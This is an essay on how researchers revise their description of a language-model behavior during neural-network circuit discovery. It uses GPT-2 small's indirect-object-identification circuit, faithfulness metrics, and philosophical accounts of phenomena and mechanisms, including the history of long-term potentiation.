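# Recharacterizing the target phenomenon during neural network circuit discovery

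## Phenomena, mechanisms and circuits

In circuit discovery, researchers pick something that a trained neural network does reliably, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and look inside the network for the small set of parts that produces it. Those parts and the connections between them are the circuit. Often the circuit they find does not do quite what they set out to explain, and they revise their description of the network's behavior. They may have learned what the network was doing all along, or they may have changed the question to fit the circuit they found.

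Philosophers of science call this step recharacterization, which means rejecting one description of a phenomenon and accepting a revised one. They have argued about it mostly with examples from biology and neuroscience. Many regard it as a normal result of finding a mechanism. Colaço (2020), in *Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena*, replies that an attempt to explain a phenomenon may justify suspending judgment about the old description without justifying its replacement.

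### Data and phenomena

*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes phenomena from data. Data are individual records, such as a bubble chamber photograph or one reaction time in a memory experiment. A phenomenon is the stable fact that these records are evidence for, and theories explain phenomena rather than data.

Their main example is the melting point of lead. Repeated readings of the same sample with the same instrument vary a little, so experimenters report the mean with a standard error. The reported value, 327 degrees Celsius, need not match any actual reading. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about that temperature, but not why a particular reading was a fraction of a degree high, because the reading also depended on the purity of the sample, the position of the thermometer and the attention of the observer. In *Data and phenomena*,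 Woodward (2011) later restated the distinction and defended it against critics.

The distinction between data and phenomena also applies to language models. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model names capitals. The model's output on "The capital of France is" is one datum, and its output on "The capital of Peru is" is another. The phenomenon is the model's general tendency to rank the right city first.

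The comparison has a weakness, though. The mean of many thermometer readings estimates the melting point well only if the causes of error act independently, are roughly equal in size, push up as often as down, and add together. A model gives practically the same scores each time it runs on the same prompt, so the scatter in a circuit study comes mostly from differences between prompts, which may not cancel out. An average over two hundred countries will hide the fact that a model ranks Sydney above Canberra as Australia's capital, even though that ranking may mean the researcher has misdescribed the phenomenon.

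### Mechanisms and characterizations

Starting in the 1990s, a group of philosophers called the "new mechanists" based an account of explanation on the practice of biologists, who explain things by showing how they work more often than by citing laws. Their definitions of a mechanism differ in detail, but many of them accept the minimal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015): a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, illustrate their own, similar definition with the heart. Its parts include chambers, which contract and relax, and valves, which stop blood from flowing backwards. The heart pumps blood only because the layout and timing of these parts are right.

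On this view, every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines which parts and activities belong to the mechanism. For example, the heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but explaining the sound involves a somewhat different set of parts and activities than explaining the pumping. Researchers who misdescribe the phenomenon can therefore be wrong about which parts matter.

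The search starts from a description of the phenomenon, called a characterization. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver treats the phenomenon to be modeled as, in many cases, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and works through the example of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell. Its features include a rapid rise in voltage to about +35 millivolts, a fall to below the resting level, and a period in which the cell is harder to excite. Its precipitating conditions, which bring it about, are a range of disturbances to the cell's resting voltage. Its inhibiting conditions, which block it, include the presence of tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops sodium from entering the cell through its channels. Craver says a characterization should also cover modulating conditions, such as the cell's diameter, that change the pulse, as well as how the cell behaves in laboratory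 set-ups that would never occur in a living animal. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the simpler example that yeast ferments when glucose and the molecule ADP are available and oxygen is not.

Characterizing a phenomenon does not explain it, and a scientist can do it very well while knowing little about the mechanism. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predicted the course of the action potential very well, but they insisted that the equations were only an empirical description of how the membrane's permeability changes. Other researchers worked out the ion channels responsible over the following decades.

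### What a transformer does

Most language models in the circuit literature are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, the components of each layer read the current vector and add their output to it.

The two main kinds of component are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads. An MLP works on each position separately, while an attention head moves information from some positions to others. The head computes a "query" at the receiving position, and a "key" and a "value" at that position and each earlier one. It scores the query against each key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the receiving position. In "The capital of France is", a head might put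 most of its weight on "France" and so bring information about France to the final position, where the model predicts the next token.

After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If "Paris" has a logit of 14 and "Rome" a logit of 9, the logit difference is 5, and the model gives "Paris" about 148 times the probability of "Rome".

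Every component adds to a vector that later components read, so a researcher can draw the model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. A circuit is part of that graph. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write the network as $G = (V, E)$, a set of nodes and a set of edges, and the circuit as $C = (V_C, E_C)$, where $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$. They take the nodes to be neurons, while most circuit studies of transformers use whole attention heads and MLPs. Their survey also adopts Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism, so people in the field themselves link the two literatures.

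### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

To test whether a proposed subgraph is a circuit, researchers intervene on the model while it runs. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution by overwriting its output and observe how the prediction changes. To test a whole circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the circuit alone still gives the full model's result.

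The simplest way to overwrite a component's output is with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value and can push the model into a state it never enters in normal use. Many researchers prefer to use the component's average output across a set of prompts. Others use patching, in which they run the model on a second prompt, store the component's output, and paste it into the run on the first prompt. In the capitals example, a researcher would run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and store the outputs of all components. She would then run it on "The capital of France is", replace the output of every component outside the proposed circuit with its stored value from the Italy prompt, and read the logits. If the circuit carries the information about the country, the model should still favor Paris.

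Faithfulness measures how well it does so. In its plainest form it is a ratio:

$$F = \frac{\text{logit difference with the circuit alone}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}$$

In the example above, the full model's logit difference is 14 − 9 = 5. If the circuit alone gives Paris 11 and Rome 7, a difference of 4, then $F = 4/5 = 0.8$, and the circuit recovers 80 percent of the effect. Both logits have fallen, but $F$ depends only on the difference between them. Some researchers first subtract a baseline from both differences. This baseline is the logit difference that remains when the model has no information specific to the input. With a baseline of 1, the same circuit would score (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

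A circuit that matches the model perfectly scores 1, so a score above 1 is also a mismatch. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest a reading that later words rule out. The circuit for one type of sentence scored 0.20. The circuit for another type scored 3.48, meaning its preference was about three and a half times as strong as the model's. In a second model, Gemma-2-2b, one circuit scored 0.07. The researchers concluded that this circuit needed many more parts, not that they had misdescribed the behavior, though a low score alone is compatible with either explanation.

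It would also be compatible with a third diagnosis, that the test was at fault. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that any such test involves, including the replacement value, the token positions to ablate, and whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. These choices change the scores. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), using average values as replacements tended to give higher faithfulness than using zeros on two of three tasks, and about the same on the third. A score of 1 also means little unless the circuit's size is considered, because the entire network, taken as its own circuit, always scores 1.

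### Prompts as conditions, metrics as features

The philosophers' vocabulary matches the engineers' fairly well. A circuit study rarely contains a paragraph headed "characterization", but researchers characterize the phenomenon when they choose a set of prompts and a metric to compute on them. In Craver's terms, the prompts are the inputs of the mapping, and the metric picks out the relevant aspect of the output.

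| Characterizing a phenomenon | Setting up a circuit study | Naming capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The metric | Logit of the right capital minus logit of another capital |
| Precipitating conditions | The set of prompts | "The capital of X is", for a list of countries |
| Inhibiting conditions | Prompts on which the behavior fails, if anyone tried them | The same sentence with a made-up country |
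| What the explanation must account for | The difference between the prompts and the contrasting prompts | One country in place of another |

As Miller and colleagues point out, patching a component or replacing its output with an average removes only the information that varies across the prompts. Suppose researchers patch a prompt about France with outputs stored from a prompt about Italy. Both prompts ask for a capital, so the stored outputs still carry that information. The components that detect it can be left out of the circuit without lowering the score, and the circuit has to account only for the choice of country.

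If the researcher keeps the French prompt but changes the contrast to "The language of France is", with a metric that compares "Paris" with "French", the two prompts share a country and differ in the question. The circuit can now leave out components that only register the country, but it has to include those that register the question. She may still say that she is explaining how the model completes "The capital of France is", but the circuit now has a different task. If she used zeros as the replacement, the task would be larger, because the circuit would also have to supply whatever general grammar the sentence needs. Miller and colleagues conclude more generally that the ablation method helps determine which task a circuit has to perform.

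The working characterization in a circuit study is therefore defined partly by the experiment's code, and it may be narrower than the description in the abstract. The inhibiting conditions are usually the least developed part. Researchers tend to collect prompts on which the model succeeds, reasonably, because success is what they want to explain, but these prompts give little information about where the behavior stops.

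### Three objects of revision

When a circuit does not fit the description of a behavior, researchers may revise that description, the account of the mechanism, or the label on a component. Published work does not always distinguish between these revisions.

Suppose the capitals model also answers "Sydney" for Australia and "Istanbul" for Turkey. The researchers might now say that it names a country's best-known city rather than its capital, which changes the features in the characterization. If they instead found that the model names capitals correctly only for European countries, they would change the conditions. Either change is recharacterization in the strict sense, and researchers can gather the evidence for it from prompts and outputs, without examining the model's internals.

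The description of the phenomenon may instead be right and the proposed mechanism wrong. The researchers believed that an attention head looked up the capital, but further patching indicates that an MLP looks it up at the position of "France" and the head only carries the result to the end of the sentence. They revise the circuit, but the prompts, the metric and the full model's scores don't change.

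Of the three, labels are the easiest to misread. Researchers commonly name a head after the task on which they first noticed it. If they test their "capital head" on prompts outside the original set, such as "The language of Japan is", and find that it plays the same role there, they have reason to rename it a country-fact head. The model still names capitals under the same conditions as before, perhaps through the same connections. But the new name can look like a new description of the behavior, because the old name referred to that behavior.

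## Stating the behavior before searching for its circuit

Nobody can tell whether researchers have revised their description of a behavior without knowing the original description. In a circuit study, that description depends mainly on four choices: the prompts, the metric, the contrasting prompts, and the result that would count as failure. Researchers can make all four choices before they look inside the model. If they wait until afterwards, they may unintentionally make choices that suit the circuit they found.

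The most studied circuit in a language model shows how much depends on these choices. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and "John" is the subject. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and chose it because it occurs in ordinary English and a short algorithm solves it.

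### Prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "After B and A went to the (place), B gave a (object) to". They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a short list of common words. Each template has two versions, one with the subject's name first and one with the other name first. Every inserted word is a single token, so a given position holds the same kind of word in every prompt made from the same template.

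Templates let a researcher change one name, keep everything else fixed, and attribute any difference in the output to the name. But a narrow set of prompts can fit several descriptions of the behavior equally well. Wang and colleagues describe the right answer as the name that is not the subject of the last clause. In all 15 templates, it is also the only name that occurs just once, so a model that tracks grammatical roles and a model that detects repeated names would give the same answers. The templates also don't fully match the written description. Wang and colleagues write that the subject always gives an object to the other person, but in two templates the pair have a long argument and then one "said to" the other.

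Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend narrow variations when exploring and a wide set of prompts when confirming a hypothesis. The wide set should vary everything mentioned in the hypothesis. They also warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

After finding their circuit, Wang and colleagues tried a wider range of prompts. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" on 23.4 percent of prompts, compared with 0.7 percent of the original ones. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues got the idea for this test from the circuit, but running it requires only prompts and outputs, and they acknowledge that someone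 could have found these examples without the circuit. Other researchers later altered the IOI prompts in other ways.

### Metrics

Wang and colleagues measured the full model on 100,000 prompts. The mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3 percent of the time. Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49 percent.

These figures are compatible because the model nearly always assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one, but also assigns a lot of probability to other words. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". On a prompt with exactly average values, "Mary" would get 49 percent and "John" about 1.4 percent, leaving about half for the rest of the vocabulary.

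A more recent figure comes from a stricter test, so it only appears to contradict the earlier one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 percent of IOI prompts right. They had the model generate three tokens, taking the most probable one each time, and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. "Mary" therefore had to be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary, not just "John". They say their result is within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 2022 paper contains no accuracy of this kind.

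The prompts differed as well. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 300 prompts from four templates, and new random draws gave accuracies of up to 85.7 percent. Still, the scoring rule probably explains most of the gap. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared only the two names, as Wang and colleagues had, and counted 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, an accuracy of 99.1 percent.

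Most of the failures in the 2026 audit occurred when John gave "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected an internal feature that responds to cryptographic keys, but removing it slightly lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts, from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. A simpler possibility is that the model predicts "the" because that word often follows "the keys to", as in "the keys to the car". If so, it may still rank "Mary" above "John" on these prompts, and a researcher who used the logit difference would see no failure.

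These metrics suit different questions. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs together, so a component's contribution to the logit difference depends relatively little on what the other components do. Its effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting value. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 50 percent to 88 percent, but a probability of 0.1 percent only to 0.7 percent. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. However, it can go up because the wrong name's logit fell, so a patch that merely damages the model may look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two names separately for this reason.

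Probability is better for explaining why the model says "Mary" at all, since it also reflects the components that favor names over other words. Accuracy is closest to what a user would notice, but a head's contribution affects it only by changing the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy better for confirming a circuit than for finding one.

The metric also affects which heads researchers find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" in each prompt to "Mary", then restored the original output of one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the probability of the original answer, they missed head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, counting from zero), which Wang and colleagues had identified and which works against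 the right name. After the change to the prompt, that probability averaged only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. They did detect the head when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor.

### Contrasting prompts

To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these prompts, and none is the obvious answer.

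They had also considered replacing activations with zeros, which gave noisy results, or with averages over the IOI prompts themselves. Those averages would preserve the fact that one name occurs twice, so leaving the heads that detect the repetition out of the circuit would not lower its score.

The researchers also averaged within each template separately. The word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a name in another, so an average across templates would mix grammatical roles. An average within a template preserves the grammar, along with whatever information makes the model assign a high probability to a person's name after "gave a drink to". The heads outside the circuit still supply this information after the researchers have "removed" them.

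The circuit therefore explains why the model chooses "Mary" over "John" given that it expects a name, but not why it expects a name. The logit difference has the same limit, because a head that raises both names equally leaves it unchanged. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage of the metric, because they would not include a head that promotes all names in the IOI circuit, even though such a head may be important. Miller and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher, who should use zeros if she wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model expect a name.

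Wang and colleagues also took the MLPs as given, leaving all of them running throughout. When they removed every MLP after the first, the mean logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit on average. The MLPs therefore matter to the choice between the names, but the circuit does not explain how.

Studying the narrower behavior is reasonable, and that behavior may be the only part a short algorithm can describe. But a reader who learns that the circuit explains how GPT-2 small "performs" indirect object identification could easily expect it to explain more. The circuit can't account for the 49 percent probability, and if the model's first word after "the keys to" is usually not a name, the circuit can't account for that either.

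A different contrast would also have led to different heads. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they detected at most one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every technique they tried. They suggest that the first contrast traces which name is the indirect object and where it appears, while the second traces where the model processes the names.

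### The 2022 circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model carries out an algorithm with three steps:

1. Find the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the one that is left.

They looked for the responsible heads by working backward from the output with a technique they called path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it does not separate direct effects from indirect ones. For path patching, they picked a sending head and a receiver, ran the model on an IOI prompt and on its three-name counterpart, and stored every head's output. They then repeated the IOI run, holding every head at its stored IOI output except the sender, which they set to its output from the three-name prompt, and recorded the input the receiver would get. In a final run, they gave the receiver this altered input and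 let all later components run normally. If the logit difference dropped, the sender was passing useful information directly to the receiver.

Wang and colleagues found three heads that contributed strongly to the right answer when the receiver was the model's final output. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated each one attending entirely to a name and looked at which tokens it would promote. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They called the three heads name mover heads.

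They then made the name movers' queries the receiver, to see what directs their attention to "Mary", and found four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject). When the researchers patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so the researchers looked for the heads that supply information there and found the ones that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

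| Class | Heads | Job in the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using information from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
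| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the prediction |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Some of these heads fit the algorithm better than others. Earlier researchers had defined an induction head as one that finds a previous occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads instead help to indicate that "John" has appeared before and where, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how. The negative name movers are not part of the algorithm. The researchers guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong, and later work gave a broader account of them. The researchers found the backup heads only when they removed all three name movers and the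 logit difference fell by just 5 percent.

The second step of the algorithm also turned out to be more specific than it sounds. The S-inhibition heads send a signal about which name to avoid and another about which position to avoid. By patching in outputs from prompts with altered signals, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

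where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is the same for the name, with 0 for a random name. If both signals are intact, the formula gives 3.30, close to the measured 3.55. If only the position is reversed, it gives −1.32, and the model prefers "John". So the circuit discards the repeated name mostly by avoiding the place where it first stood. This detail changes the account of the mechanism, while the description of the behavior stays as it was.

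### Three tests and a missing threshold

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. Here, $F(C)$ is the mean logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ is the mean logit difference of the full model.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit's score to be close to the full model's. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the effect.

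*Completeness* is meant to catch a circuit that leaves out redundant parts. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and either one is enough. A circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working and the model carries on. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, therefore, the gap

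$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues could only try some of them. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. A greedy search, which added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found a gap of 3.09. That is 87 percent of the model's original logit difference, and the circuit failed the test. The sets that did the damage mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

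*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter in some situation. For example, when the other three S-inhibition heads have been removed, also removing head 8.10 reduces the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but the threshold was low enough that the weakest passed with a contribution of about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness isn't enough to judge a circuit. Wang and colleagues built a simpler, 13-head circuit without the negative name movers, the backup heads and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But the simpler circuit did much worse than the 26-head one when they removed whole classes of heads. A researcher who had committed to faithfulness as the only test would have had no reason to prefer the more complete circuit.

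The 2022 paper never specifies how small or large these scores have to be. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tests support their explanation but also point to gaps in it. That is a fair summary, but a gap of 87 percent could equally count as a refutation, and without a threshold set beforehand, there is no way to decide between the two readings.

A threshold is useful only if the researcher also fixes the test procedure. Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test on the IOI circuit and found that the median score rose well above 100 percent when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. The score also rose when they computed percentages before averaging instead of after, and it rose steadily as they used more three-name prompts to compute the replacement values. The size of the circuit also depends on the threshold. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), which considers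 only heads at the last token position, three heads are enough at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.95 the smallest set found has four.

All three original tests average over prompts that the model nearly always gets right. Zhang and colleagues argue that a circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes. In their version of the faithfulness test, which subtracts a baseline, the 2022 circuit scored 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but reproduced only 15.2 percent of the model's errors. On the other prompts the model got wrong, the circuit preferred the correct name.

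They then searched for what was missing. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced on fresh prompts from 14.2 to 75.1 percent and lowered agreement on the others by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind never reproduced more than 41.3 percent of the errors. Part of the missing information concerned the object, which has no role in the three-step algorithm. When they gave the added heads information about a "snack" in place of the real object, the correct name returned on 107 of the 137 errors that the additions had recovered.

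A researcher could reply that errors make up less than 1 percent of the prompts and that she set out to explain how the model succeeds. This is sensible if she took this position before seeing the results. Otherwise, she has narrowed the behavior to the part her circuit explains.

### A specification for IOI

The table below is a specification that a researcher could write before searching for the IOI circuit. The prompts, metric and contrast follow Wang and colleagues. The numerical thresholds are illustrative, and another researcher might defend different ones. If exploration gives the researcher good reasons to change an entry, she should record the change and test it on new prompts.

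| Item | Entry for IOI |
|---|---|
| Behavior | GPT-2 small ranks the name that is not the subject of the last clause above the name that is |
| Prompts | 15 templates in both name orders, with separate results for each template and object |
| Metric | Mean logit difference between the two names; as a check, the right name's probability and how often it is the model's first word |
| Contrast | The same template with three unrelated names, averaged within each template |
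| Taken as given | The grammar of the sentence, the expectation of a name, all MLPs |
| Rival description | The model ranks a name that occurs once above a name that occurs twice |
| The description fails if | The full model ranks the right name higher on fewer than 95 percent of prompts, either in any template or when both names occur twice |
| The circuit fails if | Faithfulness is below 0.8 or above 1.2; or removing some set of heads opens a gap of more than 20 percent of the full logit difference; or the circuit reproduces fewer than half of the model's errors |

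By these standards, the 2022 circuit passes on faithfulness, at 0.87, but fails the other two conditions. The description of the behavior also fails, because the model ranks the right name higher on only about 77 percent of the prompts in which both names occur twice. This failure occurs in the full model, without ablation, so adding heads to the circuit would not fix it.

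## Deciding whether a mismatch justifies a new description

The full model's outputs alone show that the IOI description is inaccurate for prompts in which both names occur twice. The circuit's failures are harder to interpret because they concern the mechanism, and the description of the behavior could be accurate despite them. Philosophers of mechanism disagree about whether findings about a mechanism can justify a new description of what it produces.

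### How explanations change the question

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson argued that models feed back into how researchers describe the phenomena they are explaining. Researchers model what they set out to explain, find that the model explains something a little different, and restate their target. Bechtel and Richardson called this reconstituting the phenomenon.

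In one of their examples, geneticists originally took a Mendelian trait to be a visible characteristic of an organism and hoped to explain each trait by a single gene. But visible characteristics usually depend on many genes acting together, so single genes could not explain how organisms inherit them. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers moved to a target that single genes could explain: the enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction in the cell. A geneticist could have said she was explaining Mendelian traits both before and after this change, but she would have meant different things by the term.

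The genetics example shows that explanatory success can influence what scientists try to explain. It is weaker evidence that a mechanism can prove an old description wrong. Geneticists replaced a hard question with one they could answer, but their earlier descriptions of people's heights and eye colors were still accurate, and those traits still needed an explanation.

Kronfeldner (2015), in *Reconstituting Phenomena*, distinguishes two ways scientists make such moves when the causes are too complex to handle at once. They can move down, by decomposing the original phenomenon and explaining one of its parts, as the geneticists did. Or they can move up, to a more abstract phenomenon that consists of differences. For example, genes alone can't explain one person's height, because genes and environment interact throughout development, but a difference in genes may still explain the average difference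 in height between men and women.

Circuit researchers redescribe phenomena at both lower and higher levels. A researcher moves to a lower level when she shifts from asking how a model completes "The capital of France is" to asking how one MLP turns "France" into information about Paris. Using the logit difference moves her to a higher level, because it changes the question from why the model outputs "Mary" to why it gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

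According to Kronfeldner, scientists make such moves for pragmatic reasons, adapting phenomena to the perspective they prefer. They can make either move even when the original description contains no error. The upward move is risky because a researcher attached to a particular cause can keep changing the question until that cause is the answer.

### Lumping and splitting errors

In a 2013 book on the discovery of mechanisms, Carl Craver and Lindley Darden write that researchers may recharacterize a supposed phenomenon, or discard it, as they learn more about what produces it. Researchers can discover from the mechanism that they have made a lumping error, by treating two phenomena with different mechanisms as one, or a splitting error, by treating one phenomenon as several.

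Suppose researchers study a language model's answers to "The capital of France is" and "The French government sits in" as separate behaviors, but find the same circuit behind both. On Craver and Darden's account, they have reason to suspect a splitting error. If they instead find that one attention head supplies the capitals of European countries and another supplies the rest, they have reason to suspect that "naming capitals" lumps two behaviors together.

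Craver put the point more strongly in 2004, writing that "dissociating realizers mandates splitting kinds". A realizer is the mechanism that produces a phenomenon in a given case, and two realizers are dissociable if one can work without the other. Under this principle, researchers who find dissociable mechanisms behind a single kind of phenomenon must split that kind.

Craver's example was memory. After surgery to remove his hippocampus, the patient H.M. could no longer form memories of events. Yet he could learn new tasks, although he had no conscious memory of practicing them. Psychologists now distinguish declarative memory, for facts and events, from procedural memory, for skills. Craver took the research on H.M. to show that the two have distinct mechanisms and that a single category of memory had lumped them together.

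But H.M.'s case doesn't settle whether mechanisms alone can justify a split, because the evidence also concerned what he could do. Losing the hippocampus blocked one kind of learning and spared another, so the two kinds differ in their inhibiting conditions. The two kinds of memory also differ in their features, since only one comes with conscious recollection. Someone with no view about mechanisms could have divided memory the same way using only this sort of evidence.

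### The case for suspending judgment

Colaço's objection starts from what a characterization is for. Researchers want to predict when a phenomenon will occur, to build theories about its role in a larger system, and to bring it about or prevent it. For these purposes a characterization has to be accurate, which means that the listed features occur together and that they occur under the listed conditions. The mechanism is not on either list. From there the argument runs as follows:

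1. Two different mechanisms can start under the same conditions and have the same effects.
2. If they do, a single characterization is accurate for both, and finding two mechanisms does not contradict it.
3. But different parts may respond to different causes or have different effects, so the finding is a reason to check whether the characterization is accurate everywhere.
4. Until they have checked, researchers should suspend judgment about the characterization.
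5. They should reject it if they observe other features under the stated conditions, or the stated features under conditions that the characterization rules out.
6. They should accept a revised version only if the evidence also indicates what the revision should be.

A hybrid car illustrates the first three steps. It accelerates when the driver presses the pedal, whether the petrol engine or the electric motor is running. Learning that the car has both doesn't yet give the driver a reason to think it accelerates in two ways, but it does give her a reason to test it uphill and at high speed, where the engine and motor might behave differently. If they don't differ there or anywhere else she cares about, a description with two kinds of acceleration would only be harder to use.

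Colaço takes his account of suspending judgment from the philosopher Jane Friedman, who argues that people can suspend judgment only about claims they have considered, and that in doing so they ask a question and seek an answer. Researchers who have suspended judgment about the old description test it further, while those who have rejected it look for a new one.

Even if a mechanistic finding did show that a description was wrong, it might not show how to correct it. For example, we can know that two heads supply capitals without knowing whether the resulting behaviors differ in accuracy, sensitivity to wording, or some other respect.

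### Long-term potentiation

Colaço defends his view with the history of long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between nerve cells. Mechanists often use LTP as an example themselves. In 1966 the physiologist Terje Lømo reported stimulating cells in the hippocampi of anesthetized rabbits with strong electrical inputs in quick succession. For minutes afterwards, the cells on the receiving side responded more strongly and with less delay.

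Lømo and Tim Bliss then measured how strong the stimulation had to be, and found no evidence that electrode placement caused the effect. Bliss and Tony Gardner-Medwin repeated the experiment on rabbits without anesthesia and found potentiation there too, so they widened the stated conditions to include approximately normal physiology. By 1973, the three researchers had improved the description of LTP just by testing when it occurred, without trying to explain it.

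From the late 1970s, other researchers identified the molecules involved. An important one is the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving cell that responds to the chemical messenger glutamate. As the mechanism became clearer, two discrepancies appeared.

Long-term potentiation (LTP) in the hippocampus has an early and a late phase. In the early phase, activated NMDA receptors set off reactions that bring more AMPA receptors to the connection between two neurons. If stimulation continues, the cell produces new AMPA receptors in the late phase. The early phase can occur without the late one, so their mechanisms are dissociable, and Craver's 2004 principle would require splitting LTP into two kinds.

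Researchers still have not agreed on a new description of long-term potentiation (LTP). In 1993 Bliss and Graham Collingridge wrote that any distinction between its early and late phases had to be tentative. Emily Huang argued in 1998 that the phases need different stimulation and last for different lengths of time, but suggested treating LTP as one dynamic phenomenon that many factors can modulate. In 2018 Bliss and colleagues objected that the early phase varies in duration, so duration can't separate it from the late phase. They distinguished two forms, LTP1 and LTP2, and argued that the timing of the stimulation mainly determines whether one or both occur.

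The other discrepancy was between regions of the nervous system. Researchers found potentiation outside the hippocampus that seemed to fit the standard description of LTP, but some of it did not involve the NMDA receptor. They then compared what triggered potentiation in each region and how strong it became. In at least one case, the stimulation that triggers LTP through the NMDA receptor prevents another kind of potentiation. In 2004, Robert Malenka and Mark Bear wrote that LTP was clearly not a single phenomenon, and many researchers now accept splitting it into distinct phenomena.

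If different mechanisms were enough to justify a split, both discrepancies should have produced one. Doubts about the molecular findings can't explain the different outcomes either, because researchers largely agreed on the main experimental results. They argued about triggers, strength and duration, and broadly agreed only about the regions, where these clearly differed. This is good evidence for Colaço's account of how the field reasoned.

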